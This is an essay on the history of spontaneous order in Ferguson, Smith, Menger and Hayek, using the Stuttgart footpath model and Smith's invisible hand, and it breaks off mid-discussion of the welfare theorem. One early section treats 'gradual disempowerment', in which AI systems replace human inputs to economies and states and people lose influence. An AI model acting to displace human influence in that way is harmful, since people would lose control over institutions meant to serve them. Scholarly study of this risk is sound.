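# Spontaneous Order from Ferguson to Hayek, and What It Implies When AI Systems Take Over Human Decisions

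## Outcomes that people cause but nobody designs

In social theory, spontaneous order is a regular pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it. The usual examples are language, money, customary law and the market. The eighteenth-century Scottish writers Adam Ferguson and Adam Smith did much to develop the idea, and the economist Friedrich Hayek built a theory of society on it in the twentieth century. Languages and markets are too large and old for anyone to have watched them form, but a footpath across a lawn is small enough to observe from the start.

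On the Stuttgart-Vaihingen university campus in Germany, pedestrians have worn a network of trails into the grass between the straight paved paths, with crossings, junctions and a small island of grass in the middle. In *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár built a computer model of how such networks form. Each patch of ground in the model has a value for how comfortable it is to walk on. Each passing walker raises that value a little, up to a maximum, and regrowing plants slowly lower it. Every simulated walker has a starting point and a destination, and the direction of each step is a compromise between heading straight for the destination and heading for trodden ground, which attracts walkers less the farther away it is.

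At first the walkers go straight to their destinations. After a while it is easier to follow an existing trail than to clear a new one, so busy trails attract more walkers, while plants grow over the neglected ones. Trails start to merge, and people with different destinations end up sharing stretches of path. How far the trails merge depends mainly on the advantage of using existing ones, which the model defines as κ = IT/σ², where I is the strength of the footprints, T is how long an unused trail lasts and σ is how far the walkers can see. When κ is small, a direct path survives between every pair of places. When it is large, the walkers end up with the shortest network that still connects everything, but they have to take detours. Realistic values produce a simulated layout between these extremes that looks much like the one in Stuttgart, including the island.

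A planner weighing total length against convenience might have drawn the same network. Helbing and colleagues conjecture that it is the shortest one possible given the detours that walkers will accept. But no walker in the model has a map of the network or a preference about its shape. The simulation shows that these simple habits are enough to produce the pattern, so a sensible layout is not in itself evidence of a planner. It cannot prove that the students of Stuttgart choose their steps in just this way.

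### Natural, designed and undesigned

*The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982), a survey of the idea's history, distinguishes three kinds of regularity. The first kind, such as the weather, occurs regardless of what people do, though climate change has made this example less clear than it was in 1982. The second kind is designed, as when a legislature decides the wording of a statute. The third kind consists of institutions and practices, such as a language, that result from human action but that nobody intended to bring about. The footpath belongs to the third kind because walkers create it by walking, though none of them set out to make a path.

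In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume came out in 1973, Hayek thought that Greek vocabulary had hidden the category of things that people cause but nobody designs for two thousand years. The Sophists, teachers of the fifth century BC, divided things into those that exist by nature and those that exist by convention or decision, or in modern terms the natural and the artificial. But "artificial" can mean either that a thing results from human action or that it results from human design. Under both meanings weather is natural and statutes are artificial, but the two meanings classify language differently. One writer could call a language artificial because it exists only through people's speech, another could call it natural because nobody invented it, and each would be right by his own definition.

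Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, described the "natural price" of a good as one that depends on people's feelings, their estimates of its uses and even their whims, without regard to laws and decrees. In Hayek's reading, Molina and his fellow theologians used "natural" for anything that human will had not deliberately shaped, so the word covered prices as well as the weather. They saw that nobody decided the price, but they had no separate word for things that people cause without designing them.

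In his 1964 essay *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek observed that most people notice order only where somebody has arranged it, and complain of chaos elsewhere. Earlier generations credited language, morals, law, writing and money to an individual inventor or an agreement among wise men. Hardly anyone now believes this of language. Nobody decided, for instance, that English speakers should give up the word *thou*. People repeatedly chose the politer *you* to suit the person they were addressing, and over several generations *thou* dropped out of ordinary use. Hayek complained that people who accept this account of grammar still resist it for the economy.

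Hayek called the opposite of a spontaneous order an organization, meaning an order that somebody produces by arranging the parts according to a plan, as in a firm or an army. This is narrower than the everyday usage. Hayek knew that biologists speak of the organization of a living body without implying that anyone planned it, but he wanted a word that always implied design. One kind of order can also exist inside the other. A car maker is an organization, but it buys steel and sells cars in a market where nobody decided which firms would compete.

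Many things are only partly designed. When a groundskeeper paves the line that walkers have worn across a lawn, it becomes a designed path, but the design copies what the walkers did. Helbing and colleagues recommend their model to town planners and landscape gardeners for designing paths in this way. The planner or gardener estimates where people enter, where they are going and how often, lets simulated walkers wear trails, and builds the result. So it is often better to ask which features of a thing somebody chose than whether the whole thing is designed.

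Barry points out another ambiguity, in the phrase "spontaneous order". Writers use it to explain how a pattern arises from people's uncoerced actions, and also to explain how institutions survive, through something like natural selection. On the lawn both happen at once, since feet make the trails and regrowth removes some of them. In other cases one explanation can hold without the other. Barry finds the account of how order arises in a market highly plausible, because changing prices give people a reason to adjust to one another. He sees no obvious equivalent in law. A legal system may have lasted for centuries without serving the people who live under it, and an undesigned process may reach a dead end that people can leave only by deliberate reasoning. Barry is sympathetic to the tradition, which gives some weight to his concession that an order can be undesigned without being good.

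### Inputs without steering

Steering means choosing an overall outcome and acting to bring it about. Nobody steers the network of paths in Stuttgart; each walker steers only their own walk. The walkers contribute human inputs, which are the knowledge, work, wants and decisions that people feed into a social process, whether or not they intend its outcome. On the lawn, the inputs are the places people want to reach, the number of trips they make and their patience with detours. The network depends entirely on these inputs. If the university moved its canteen, people would soon wear a new path through the grass and plants would close the old one. If everybody stayed at home, the network would disappear.

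The supply of coffee works in the same way on a far larger scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses it as an example of how an economy comes to serve its customers. People in richer parts of the world can rely on being able to buy a cup. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help supply it, most of them for their own reasons, and none of them has the task of making sure that a given town has coffee. Customers take part too, by wanting coffee and having money to pay for it, which most of them earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is simplified and that monopolies, state intervention and costs that fall on outsiders complicate it.

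Customers and workers sometimes try to steer the economy by boycotting a company, going on strike or paying extra for coffee from a grower whose methods they approve of. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit influence and distinguish it from implicit influence, which people exert just by buying what they like and doing useful work. They think implicit influence accounts for most of what drives an economy. A person who buys coffee every morning affects land use in Brazil or Ethiopia and may never think about it.

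It is hard to describe these outcomes without implying that somebody designed them. Hayek objected to phrases such as "society rewards" and "the economy allocates" because they suggest a mind that doesn't exist. The word "control" needs similar care. One might call people's influence on a process that nobody directs "unsteered human control", since the result depends on what they want and do. But it is debatable whether this counts as control, since a thousand walkers can together determine where a path runs even though none of them could have moved it alone.

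Inputs also carry knowledge. A coffee grower knows which slope ripens first, a freight agent knows which ship has room this week, and a café owner knows that the regulars dislike the new roast. This is dispersed knowledge, which many people hold in pieces and no one holds as a whole. Hayek remarked that economists had written a great deal about the division of labour and much less about the fragmentation of knowledge that comes with it. The members of a small band know more or less the same facts and have more or less the same aims, so they can act together. In a society of millions, each person knows a tiny fraction of what all of them know together, and is ignorant of most of the facts on which daily life depends. Such a person may well know less than a member of the small band and still be able to pursue a far wider range of ends, because of what other people know. The trodden grass in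 Stuttgart is a modest example. Each walker knows one destination, and the layout reflects them all, though nobody has carried out a survey.

### The line of authors

Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733), a Dutch doctor who settled in London, scandalised readers by arguing that private vices such as vanity and greed could bring public benefits. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) described how people come to cooperate without any agreement. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, two men row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Hume thought that gold and silver had become money, and words had acquired their meanings, in the same way. Hayek credited Mandeville and Hume with first making it clear that things people cause but do not design form a class of their own.

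Adam Ferguson (1723–1816), a Scottish philosopher and historian, gave such outcomes their lasting description in 1767, when he wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are the result of human action but not of human design. Adam Smith (1723–1790), the founder of modern economics, argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people who pursue their own gain can promote an end they never intended. One of the book's examples is a labourer's woollen coat. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, recounts that Smith asked readers to marvel at the thousands of people whose unseen cooperation goes into making it.

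In 1883, Carl Menger (1840–1921), who founded the Austrian school of economics, turned the idea into a research problem by asking how institutions that serve the common welfare can arise without a common will to establish them. He asked this about money and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Menger, Carl (1840-1921)*, also about law, morals and trade customs. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), a later Austrian who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974, added the argument from dispersed knowledge, which gave a reason why a society might do better without an overall plan. Hayek himself largely constructed this intellectual lineage, and the earlier writers had concerns that do not always fit it.

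### When AI systems supply the inputs

All these writers assumed that the inputs came from people. That assumption is weakening as AI agents spread. These are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating, for a person, for a firm or on their own behalf. Suppose that delivery robots made most of the trips across the Stuttgart lawn. There would still be a network of trails, perhaps a tidier one, but it would follow the robots' routes. Students might notice little difference if the robots were fetching their lunch, but if the robots were mostly carrying parts to one another, the paths would gradually stop leading where students wanted to go, although nobody had decided to exclude them.

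Few people have ever steered anything as large as an economy or a language. If people have shaped their history mainly by contributing to such systems, what do they lose when AI makes those contributions instead? Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people only because they needed human participation, so people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces that participation. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can collect and process much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no centre could gather, which makes central direction more feasible and more efficient. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect that unless people change course, AI agents will form a vast economy of their own that nobody has designed,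 closely entangled with the human one.

Forecasts differ on whether a central authority will make the decisions or many agents will make them in an economy that nobody designed. Gradual disempowerment could happen either way.

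## Ferguson: institutions that nations stumble upon

Adam Ferguson grew up on the edge of the Scottish Highlands, and his Gaelic helped him become chaplain to the Black Watch, a Highland regiment. He later taught moral philosophy in Edinburgh. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he traces how societies develop from bands of hunters into commercial states, and asks what they lose in the process. His remark about human action and human design is in a Part III section on political "establishments", meaning settled institutions such as ranks, laws and forms of government. He says little about markets there. AdamSmithWorks' *Human Action, But Not Human Design*, a reader's guide to the book, describes this part as a theory of how state institutions emerge, which is not quite the idea of spontaneous order that people now associate with him.

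### Near advantages and distant results

The section starts with people who have no laws or formal government, only leaders they choose to respect. In trying to remove a present inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage, they reach ends that, in Ferguson's words, "even their imagination could not anticipate". In his first example, a man claims a field and declares that he will leave it to his heirs. Without knowing it, he has started to lay the foundation of civil law. Ferguson doesn't spell out the steps in between, but a claim that outlives its owner needs rules about who inherits, and somebody has to settle the quarrels that follow.

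Another man places himself under a leader. He may admire the leader's courage or family, and he does not realise that his choice will later become a duty. His example helps to make subordination permanent. Ferguson writes that, under cover of this subordination, "the rapacious were to seize his possessions" and the arrogant were to claim his service. The undesigned result harms the kind of person who brought it about. An undesigned order need not be good, as Barry conceded, so Craig Smith (2003), in *The Idea of Spontaneous Order in Liberal Political Thought*, asks for a further argument that any particular one serves people well. Ferguson gives his two examples in consecutive sentences and offers no such argument for either.

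Ferguson thinks most people readily make plans, but anyone who plans for others meets opposition from those who would rather plan for themselves. He therefore sees two obstacles to such planning: the planner's ignorance and other people's resistance. Hayek later concentrated on the ignorance. Ferguson concludes that circumstances direct the mass of people, who seldom change course to follow one person's plan.

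In a famous sentence, Ferguson writes that even in ages that think themselves enlightened, people act in blindness to the future, and nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hayek shortened these words for the title of an essay (Heath, 2014, *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*), dropping the word "execution". The word is worth keeping because Ferguson's people have many designs, and his point is that the institutions they end up with do not carry out any of them.

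He supports this with a saying of Oliver Cromwell, the country gentleman who came to rule England after its civil wars: a man never climbs higher than when he does not know where he is going. The idea seems to be that someone without a fixed goal keeps taking opportunities as they arise, rather than stopping once he has reached it. Ferguson thinks the saying applies even better to communities. He argues that they go through their greatest revolutions where nobody intends any change, and that even the shrewdest politicians do not always know where their projects are taking the state.

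Ferguson's footnote cites the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, a French churchman and political intriguer of Cromwell's time. Heath finds the choice paradoxical because Retz, influenced by Machiavelli, believed that great men could change the course of history. The footnote may simply give the source of Cromwell's saying, which comes in the next line. Heath also observes that Ferguson's sentence does not strictly rule out great men. Cromwell could have changed England a great deal without producing a result that he or anyone else had planned.

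Ferguson goes too far when he adds that no people ever formed a constitution by agreement or copied a government from a plan. Twenty years later, delegates met in Philadelphia and wrote a constitution for the United States. But they reached their text by bargaining, and they made no provision for the political parties that soon came to organise American government. The example refutes Ferguson's claim about constitutions, but not his more modest claim that people don't know where their projects will lead.

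### Romulus and Lycurgus

Many nations nevertheless credit their institutions to a founder, as the Romans did with Romulus and the Spartans with the lawgiver Lycurgus. Ferguson argues that people tell these stories because they find it simplest to suppose that an institution, like a book, has an author. They then credit the founder with foreseeing what later generations learned only by experience.

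Ferguson doubts the legends partly because of what he saw around him. Educated people in his own century worked hard to find improvements and still could not break free of customs they knew to be inconvenient, so he finds it hard to believe that early Romans were more pliable. He also thinks that people in simple societies have the least desire for reform because they notice the fewest defects, however obvious those defects seem to outsiders.

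Romulus is also unlikely to have designed the Roman senate. According to legend, he killed his brother to rule alone, so he would hardly have wanted a council to restrain him. Ferguson suggests that Romulus probably found a class of men who insisted on having a say, and he could not proceed without them. Rome then acquired lasting institutions while looking for temporary solutions and settling the claims of rival parties.

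The argument about Romulus is ingenious but weak, since it relies on one part of a legend to discredit another. Ferguson finds better evidence by comparing nations. Senates, popular assemblies and even the common ownership of goods appear among simple nations generally, so they cannot have depended on the inventiveness of one Roman or one Spartan. He claims only that his account is probable, and he accepts that the founders took a leading part among people who already leaned towards the same institutions.

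### Freedom as a by-product of quarrels

Ferguson's example of the man who follows a leader shows how undesigned institutions can drift towards oppression, and he sees the same danger in developed states. Princes, nobles, priests and common people all press their own claims. Any one of these groups, unchecked, would bring about despotism or anarchy, although few of its members aim at either. The main safeguard is resistance from the other groups. In free states one party proposes a law, another opposes it and a third amends it, until it is a compromise they have forced on one another. Liberty survives through "the continued differences and oppositions of numbers" and depends little on a shared enthusiasm for fair government.

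European history provides the fullest example. Feudal nobles resisted the crown but tyrannized their own districts. Kings who wanted to weaken the nobles protected ordinary people from them and encouraged trade. In some countries this policy opened the way to royal despotism. But where the people already had representatives in government, the same policy made them wealthier and more confident, which gave them the means to restrain the king, and the result was a monarchy mixed with a republic.

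Ferguson tells a similar story about Theseus, the legendary king of Attica, who gathered the inhabitants of twelve districts into one city. This hastened the fall of the monarchy, because a crowd that sees its rulers up close is hard to overawe.

This is unsteered human control in a fairly strong sense. How free a state becomes depends on how firmly its members insist on their rights, though no party obtains the constitution it wanted. Ferguson also leaves room for deliberate effort. At the end of the section, he writes that free constitutions seldom begin as one person's scheme, but that individuals often preserve them by their vigilance. His heroes are Romans such as Cato, who unsuccessfully opposed Caesar in the last years of the republic.

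### What specialised work does to people

The division of labour, which Ferguson takes up in Part IV, also grows without a plan. A craftsman finds that he does better work when he limits himself to one part of it. A manufacturer finds that his costs fall as he divides tasks among more hands, and customers want better goods than someone who practises every trade can make. These small discoveries produce a system of occupations so complicated, Ferguson says, that the greatest human mind could not have planned it and cannot fully comprehend it even now that it exists.

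Ferguson argues that the division of labour dulls workers' minds. Many mechanical trades, he writes, succeed best when workers neither think nor feel, because they make fewer mistakes when they move a hand or a foot by habit than when they reflect. He concludes that factories do best where one can regard the workshop as "an engine, the parts of which are men". Adam Smith made a similar complaint in *The Wealth of Nations*.

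Intelligence survives in such a society, but fewer people get to exercise it. The master's abilities may grow while the labourer's go unused, and a general may gain the skill in war that his soldiers have lost. Ferguson even expects thinking to become a separate trade. He finds the same pattern in government offices, where officials who don't understand state affairs can succeed by following the procedures their predecessors left them. Specialists contribute more to their country's wealth and power than any hunter could, even if they never think about its interests, and many know nothing of human affairs outside their own trade.

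Ferguson calls ignorance the least of the poor's failings. He thinks envy of other people's wealth, the habit of always acting for profit and a constant sense of subjection do more harm. He believes that a man who thinks only of his own subsistence is unfit to help govern a nation, and that democracy is hard to preserve where occupations have made people so unlike one another. If equal rights only make every class equally servile, he writes, "we make a nation of helots, and have no free citizens". Helots were the enslaved labourers of Sparta. Ferguson shows a good deal of contempt for manual workers here, and his evidence for what factory work did to them is slight, consisting of some general observation and a reading of ancient history. Yet he holds the arrangement responsible for their condition, because he thinks the rise of a few must depress the many in every commercial state.

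### When citizens withdraw

In Part V Ferguson gives specialisation as one reason nations decline. When people know their own work well but nobody else's, no one has the outlook needed to run a nation. He quotes the Athenian statesman Pericles, who praised his fellow citizens for attending to public as well as private affairs, and suspects that Pericles said so because it was ceasing to be true. In Ferguson's view, Athens managed both politics and war worse once they had become separate professions.

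Success is another cause. People who fight a usurper for their property may show great courage and generosity. If they win, the law protects the next generation, who can devote themselves to profit or pleasure without having to defend their rights. The constitution is still free, but the citizens may become "unworthy of the freedom they possess". They assume the state will keep providing the safety that earlier generations secured by their own vigilance. Ferguson expects them to be disappointed, because when people neglect their political rights, others always invade them. In Part VI he adds that laws preserve liberty through "the influence of men resolved to be free", and that shelves of law books have no magic power to preserve it without such people.

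Ferguson is equally wary of politicians who regard every public dispute as disorder. He complains that the barriers they put up against harmful actions would prevent people from acting at all. He worries about this because he thinks freedom comes from parties resisting one another, so a government that ends their quarrels also removes the source of freedom, however good its intentions. He thought that most Romans had lost any sense of a common public life by the end of the republic. Only soldiers and the followers of some leader still took part, and, in his words, "so great an empire stood in need of a master".

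Ferguson thought that citizens could recover from a spell of political apathy if they kept the power to defend themselves, because some new alarm would bring them back to politics. In his view, lasting damage came from changes that deprived people of occasions to act as members of a public. Similarly, people could wear a neglected trail into the Stuttgart lawn again, but not if somebody had fenced off the grass. Ferguson offered his account as a warning about what commerce may lead to, without claiming that it must. Britain has kept both its commerce and its parliament in the 250 years since he wrote, which counts against any law of decline.

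### Whose design?

Ferguson denied that institutions carry out a human design, but he may have believed that they carry out a divine one. Near the beginning of the *Essay*, he writes that natural forces which combine to a good purpose are "proofs of design" from which people infer the existence of God. In Part IV he says that people credit the wisdom of nature for the work of the beaver, the ant and the bee, but credit themselves for their own institutions. He thinks they are mistaken, because human institutions also come from instinct, which nature supplies and circumstances direct. If God gave people these instincts so that societies would form, then God steers the process even though no human does.

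Craig Smith nevertheless considers the Scottish writers' explanations secular. He contrasts them with those of Giambattista Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher who had described similar reversals earlier in the eighteenth century. In one of Vico's examples, fathers try to exercise excessive authority over their dependants and end up subjecting them to the civil powers that create cities. Vico thought that Providence was using people's narrow aims to achieve larger ones. In Smith's view, the Scots tried to explain the same sort of outcome in sociological terms. He leaves open whether they believed in a providential God or only borrowed a pattern of explanation from religion.

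Heath likewise traces Ferguson's institutions to the actions of individuals rather than to the speculations of reason or the foresight of a great legislator. Hill, in *The Passionate Society* (2006), puts more weight on instinct. She sees Ferguson's major achievement as recognising that unplanned and sub-rational forces, as well as reason, keep society moving, and building a social science on that insight. But she treats his theology as part of the same system, and reads even corruption as a by-product of the human desire to develop and finally to unite with the mind of the Creator.

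Jeng-guo Chen objects to all secular readings of Ferguson and, in *Providence and Progress*, singles out the historian David Kettler for calling Ferguson's thought "fundamentally secular". In Chen's reading, Ferguson's Providence does not intervene in events. God has arranged causes and effects so that they tend towards good, and leaves the rest to people. In *The Dialectics of Religion and Secularization*, Chen describes human beings as part of both a natural history that God makes and a history that they make themselves.

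These readings differ less about causes than they seem to. The man who claims a field wants it for his family, and that wish has the same effects whether or not God planted it in him. Providence matters more when we ask whether undesigned institutions are likely to turn out well. Craig Smith opens his study with a passage in which Ferguson compares the world to an arch whose stones support one another, and describes its movements as balancing even when they seem disordered. Someone who believes this has some reason to trust that quarrelling parties will balance too. Without that belief, one needs the further argument that Smith asks for. Cornelissen (2017), in *The Secularization of Providential Order*, argues that Hayek's spontaneous order is a secular version of the providential order in Ferguson's writings. If so, Hayek needed another reason to expect good results, and his argument about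 prices and dispersed knowledge would have to supply it.

Ferguson believed in Providence, but he promises no nation a happy outcome. Rudmer Bijlsma, in *Adam Ferguson on true religion, science, and moral progress* (2023), rejects the view that Ferguson expected irreversible moral improvement as humanity's knowledge of nature grew. On Bijlsma's reading, each person is responsible for their own moral progress, and society can at most provide favourable conditions. This reading fits what Ferguson wrote about Athens and Rome better than the idea of a Providence that guarantees progress. God may have given people the instincts from which states grow, but a people that stopped defending its rights could still lose them.

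## Smith: what the invisible hand does and does not claim

Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" three times, each in a different work, and never explained it. The passages are about thunderstorms, a landlord's harvest, and where merchants keep their capital. Only the last has much to do with markets, and even there Smith claims less than people usually attribute to him.

### Jupiter and the landlord

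Smith first used the phrase in an essay on the history of astronomy, probably written before 1758 and published posthumously in 1795. He wrote that people in ancient polytheistic societies saw no god at work in ordinary events but attributed a lightning storm to "the invisible hand of Jupiter". Smith calls this superstition. He thinks philosophy, which for him included science, cures it by finding the connections that make a surprising event look ordinary. In his two later books, he uses the phrase when explaining regular patterns. *The Regularity of Irregularity* (AdamSmithWorks, 2020) traces this contrast through the scholarship. It is a little odd that he reused a phrase he had associated with superstition, and some readers have suspected a joke.

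The landlord appears in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in a chapter called *Of the Beauty Which the Appearance of Utility Bestows*. Smith argues there that people often care more about how clever a contrivance is than about what it is for. A man who is fussy about watches sells one that loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for one that loses less than a minute a fortnight, yet he is no more punctual than before. Smith thinks people want wealth in much the same way. A poor man's son admires palaces and carriages, works all his life to get them, and finds in old age that they have not made him happy. Smith is glad that people make this mistake, because it keeps them working. Without it, he thinks, they would not have cleared the forests or founded cities.

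Smith's landlord looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest himself, but his stomach holds no more than a peasant's. He has to give the rest to the people who cook his food, fit out his palace and look after his trinkets. So an invisible hand leads the rich to make "nearly the same distribution of the necessaries of life" as if everybody had owned an equal share of the land.

Smith's claim covers necessaries, chiefly food, and not luxuries such as the landlord's palace. Even so, his argument skips a step. The landlord's limited appetite explains why he doesn't eat the whole harvest, but not why other people should get roughly equal shares of it. He could feed it to his horses, sell it abroad or turn the fields into a hunting park. Smith adds that the soil always maintains nearly as many people as it can, but that could also be true of a country where hunger kept the population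 down.

The argument is stronger as a point about labour. The poor do not have to rely on the landlord's kindness, because he wants things that only their work can supply. If he needed nothing from them, the limit on how much he can eat would not protect them.

### Why the merchant stays at home

The invisible hand passage is in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter against import bans and high tariffs. Smith argues that a country can maintain only as much industry as its capital will employ, so a ban on foreign goods can't increase the total and only moves capital from one use to another. With hothouses, he says, the Scots could make very good wine at about thirty times the cost of importing it, and a law that made them do so would waste most of the capital. But this doesn't show that the owners of capital would use it well if the law left them alone.

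Smith begins by arguing that a merchant who expects about the same profit at home as abroad prefers to trade at home. He can watch his capital there, he is a better judge of the people he trusts with it, and he knows the law if they cheat him. Smith imagines an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and brings back fruit and wine. None of these goods needs to pass through Amsterdam, but the merchant is so uneasy about having all his capital far away that he brings some of them there, even though he has to pay some duties and the cost of extra loading and unloading. Smith believed he had already shown that capital in the home trade employs more of a country's people than the same capital in foreign trade. If so, the merchant's caution gives work and income to more people in his own country.

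Smith then turns to what they invest in. An owner's profit depends on the value of what his capital produces, so he looks for the most valuable product he can find. Smith defines a society's annual revenue as the exchange value of everything it produces in a year. This is the sum of the values produced by each owner's capital, so when an owner tries to increase the value of his own produce, he also increases the society's revenue. He is thinking only of his own security and gain, and an invisible hand leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention".

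The argument could fail because R goes up with one owner's v only if he doesn't reduce the others' combined v by as much or more. Smith knew that a manufacturer who gets a law passed against his competitors may do that. In the same chapter he writes that merchants and manufacturers seem to have invented the restraints on imports, and he mentions a Dutch woollen manufacturer at Abbeville, in France, who insisted that nobody else set up a similar works within thirty leagues. These people were pursuing their own gain, just as the Amsterdam merchant was. The invisible hand therefore depends on laws under which people get rich by producing things rather than by excluding rivals.

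Smith's wording is also more cautious than the usual quotation suggests. He says merchants prefer home trade only when profits are equal or nearly equal, so a merchant who could earn a good deal more abroad would presumably trade there. The invisible hand leads the merchant "in this, as in many other cases", but Smith does not claim this of all cases. The merchant "frequently" serves society better than he would if he were trying to, and society is not "always" worse off because he wasn't trying. Smith calls protection useless or hurtful in "almost all cases". He offers these as judgements from experience, and adds that he has never known much good done by people who claimed to trade for the public good.

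Smith gives two reasons why a statesman should not direct people's investments. The first is that each person can judge the opportunities in "his local situation" much better than a statesman could, a remark that Hayek later developed into a theory of prices as carriers of knowledge. The second is that nobody could safely entrust such authority to any council or senate, and that it would be most dangerous in the hands of a man foolish enough to think himself fit for it. Better information would answer only the first objection.

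### How the barons lost their power

Smith's fullest account of an undesigned change is in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations*, where he asks how the European countryside came to have regular government after centuries of private war. This account does not use the phrase "invisible hand."

In a country without foreign trade or fine manufactures, a great landowner has almost nothing to spend his surplus on, so he uses it to feed people. The Earl of Warwick is said to have fed thirty thousand a day at his various manors, though Smith suspects the number is too high. The people a lord feeds have to obey him, and so do tenants who pay him a token rent, because he can evict them whenever he likes. The lords therefore became the judges and military commanders of their own estates. Smith's example from his own lifetime is Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose estate brought in no more than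 five hundred pounds a year in rent. Lochiel tried criminal cases among his people without legal authority, and in 1745 he took eight hundred of them into the Jacobite rebellion.

Smith interprets feudal law, with its chain of duties from the king down to the smallest landowner, as a deliberate attempt to moderate the power of the great lords. It failed because it did not change enough of the property and habits that their power came from.

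Trade gradually weakened the lords' power, which the law had been unable to do. Once merchants had luxuries to sell, a lord could spend his whole income on himself. Smith writes that he might spend the price of feeding a thousand men for a year on a pair of diamond buckles, and so lose the authority he had gained by feeding them. The lords dismissed their retainers, then got rid of the tenants they didn't need, enlarged the farms and asked for higher rents. The remaining tenants would agree to pay more only if they had long leases, and a tenant with a long lease owed his landlord only what the lease and the ordinary law required.

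The lord's money still supported people, perhaps more than before, because it paid the wages of everyone who helped make his luxuries. But he now provided only a small part of each person's living, often less than a hundredth, and a craftsman with a thousand customers did not have to obey any one of them. Smith had not considered in the story of the landlord's stomach that the same harvest can feed the same number of people under both arrangements but leave them far more independent under the second.

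Once the lords had lost their private armies, they could no longer obstruct the courts. Smith calls this a revolution of the greatest importance to public happiness, and says that the lords and merchants who brought it about had no intention of serving the public. The lords wanted to show off, and the merchants wanted to make money. Each lord chose his own purchases, and together these choices had an enormous effect, but the lords would hardly have called it control, since they gave away their own power.

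The change also harmed the tenants whom landlords removed. Smith mentions "complaints of depopulation" but does not discuss them further. He also does not think that Europe took the best route. He says that growth led by the towns was slow, uncertain and contrary to the natural course of things, and he contrasts Europe, where population took at least five hundred years to double, with North American farming colonies where it doubled in twenty or twenty-five.

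Lochiel is an awkward example for Smith's theory, because luxuries had little to do with his fall. Government troops defeated the rebels at Culloden in 1746, Lochiel fled to France, and the state confiscated his estate. Smith's mechanism is plausible and explains why lords might let their followers go without a fight, but armies and deliberate policy probably mattered more than he allows.

### Pieces that move by themselves

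Smith does not conclude from the failure of feudal law that rulers should leave society alone. In a passage added to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1790, the year he died, he considers what reformers can achieve in times of civil conflict. He describes party leaders who promise to remodel the constitution and cure every grievance for good, and followers who become intoxicated with the beauty of an untried system. They love contrivance as much as the man with the fifty-guinea watch does, but they apply it to the government of a whole country.

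Smith's "man of system" is so attached to his plan that he can't bear any departure from it. He imagines he can arrange the members of a society as easily as a hand arranges chess pieces. But chess pieces move only when a hand moves them, whereas in society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". If the legislator wants people to go where they are already inclined to go, society will probably run well. If he wants them to go elsewhere, the result is disorder.

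This objection differs from the argument that planners know too little, because even a planner who knew every piece perfectly would find that the pieces moved by themselves. Ferguson had observed that people resist plans because they would rather make their own. The objection leaves considerable room for steering, since a legislator can look for policies that people will go along with. Smith grants that a statesman may need some "general, and even systematical, idea" of good policy and law, but he calls it arrogant to insist on establishing all of it at once and against all opposition. His model is Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, who could not establish the best laws and so tried to establish the best that the people could bear.

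Smith considers kings the most dangerous reformers, because they think the state exists for their benefit and try to make nobles and cities too weak to oppose them. This is in tension with Book III, where he is delighted that the nobles lost their power. He could reply that the law grew stronger when the barons lost their private armies, while the kings he condemns want nobody left who can refuse an order. That distinction is reasonable, but a king and his nobles might disagree about which case they were in.

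### Schools for dulled minds

The division of labour helped make the labourer's woollen coat affordable, but it also confines most workers to one or two simple operations. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith argues that people's ordinary work forms their minds. Someone who repeats the same few movements all his life never meets a difficulty that requires thought, so he loses the habit of thinking and usually becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. Ferguson had made a similar complaint about workshops. Smith fears that even if a society still has a few people of great ability, all the nobler parts of the human character may disappear in most of the others.

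Nobody intended this harm, and Smith describes no process that would correct it by itself. He points out that poor parents can barely support their children, who have to start work as soon as they can earn a living. After that, their work is so constant and tiring that they have little time or desire for anything else. He expects the labouring poor of every commercial society to end up in this condition unless the government takes some trouble to prevent it.

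He therefore wants the public to set up a small school in every parish or district, where children can learn to read, write and do accounts. The public can also give "small premiums, and little badges of distinction" to children who do well. Smith would even require every man to pass an examination before joining a guild or setting up a trade in a town. Parents would still pay part of the teacher's income. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Education* connects this with his belief that secure salaries make teachers lazy. He had seen this at Oxford, where he said the professors had given up even the pretence of teaching.

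Smith's proposal for a compulsory national examination fits his chessboard argument against the man of system fairly well, because it relies on a motive that people already have. A boy who wants to be a shoemaker will learn to read if he has to pass the examination first. It is more doubtful that the schools would do enough, since Smith blames the work for the harm to workers, and schooling ends before the work begins. A few years of lessons might give a pin-maker something to think about in the evening, but they would not make his job any less monotonous. Still, Smith did not think that people had to accept the bad results of an undesigned process along with the good ones.

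### Theorem, metaphor, joke or Providence

Many economists have seen the merchant passage as a forerunner of the first welfare theorem, which mathematical economists proved in the twentieth century. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. By this theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if nobody can influence prices, there is a market for everything people care about, and everyone would always like a little more of something.

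The proof starts by supposing that some other allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not have afforded their new bundle of goods at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they too could have done better. So the new allocation costs more in total than the old one. But firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the goods the new allocation requires.

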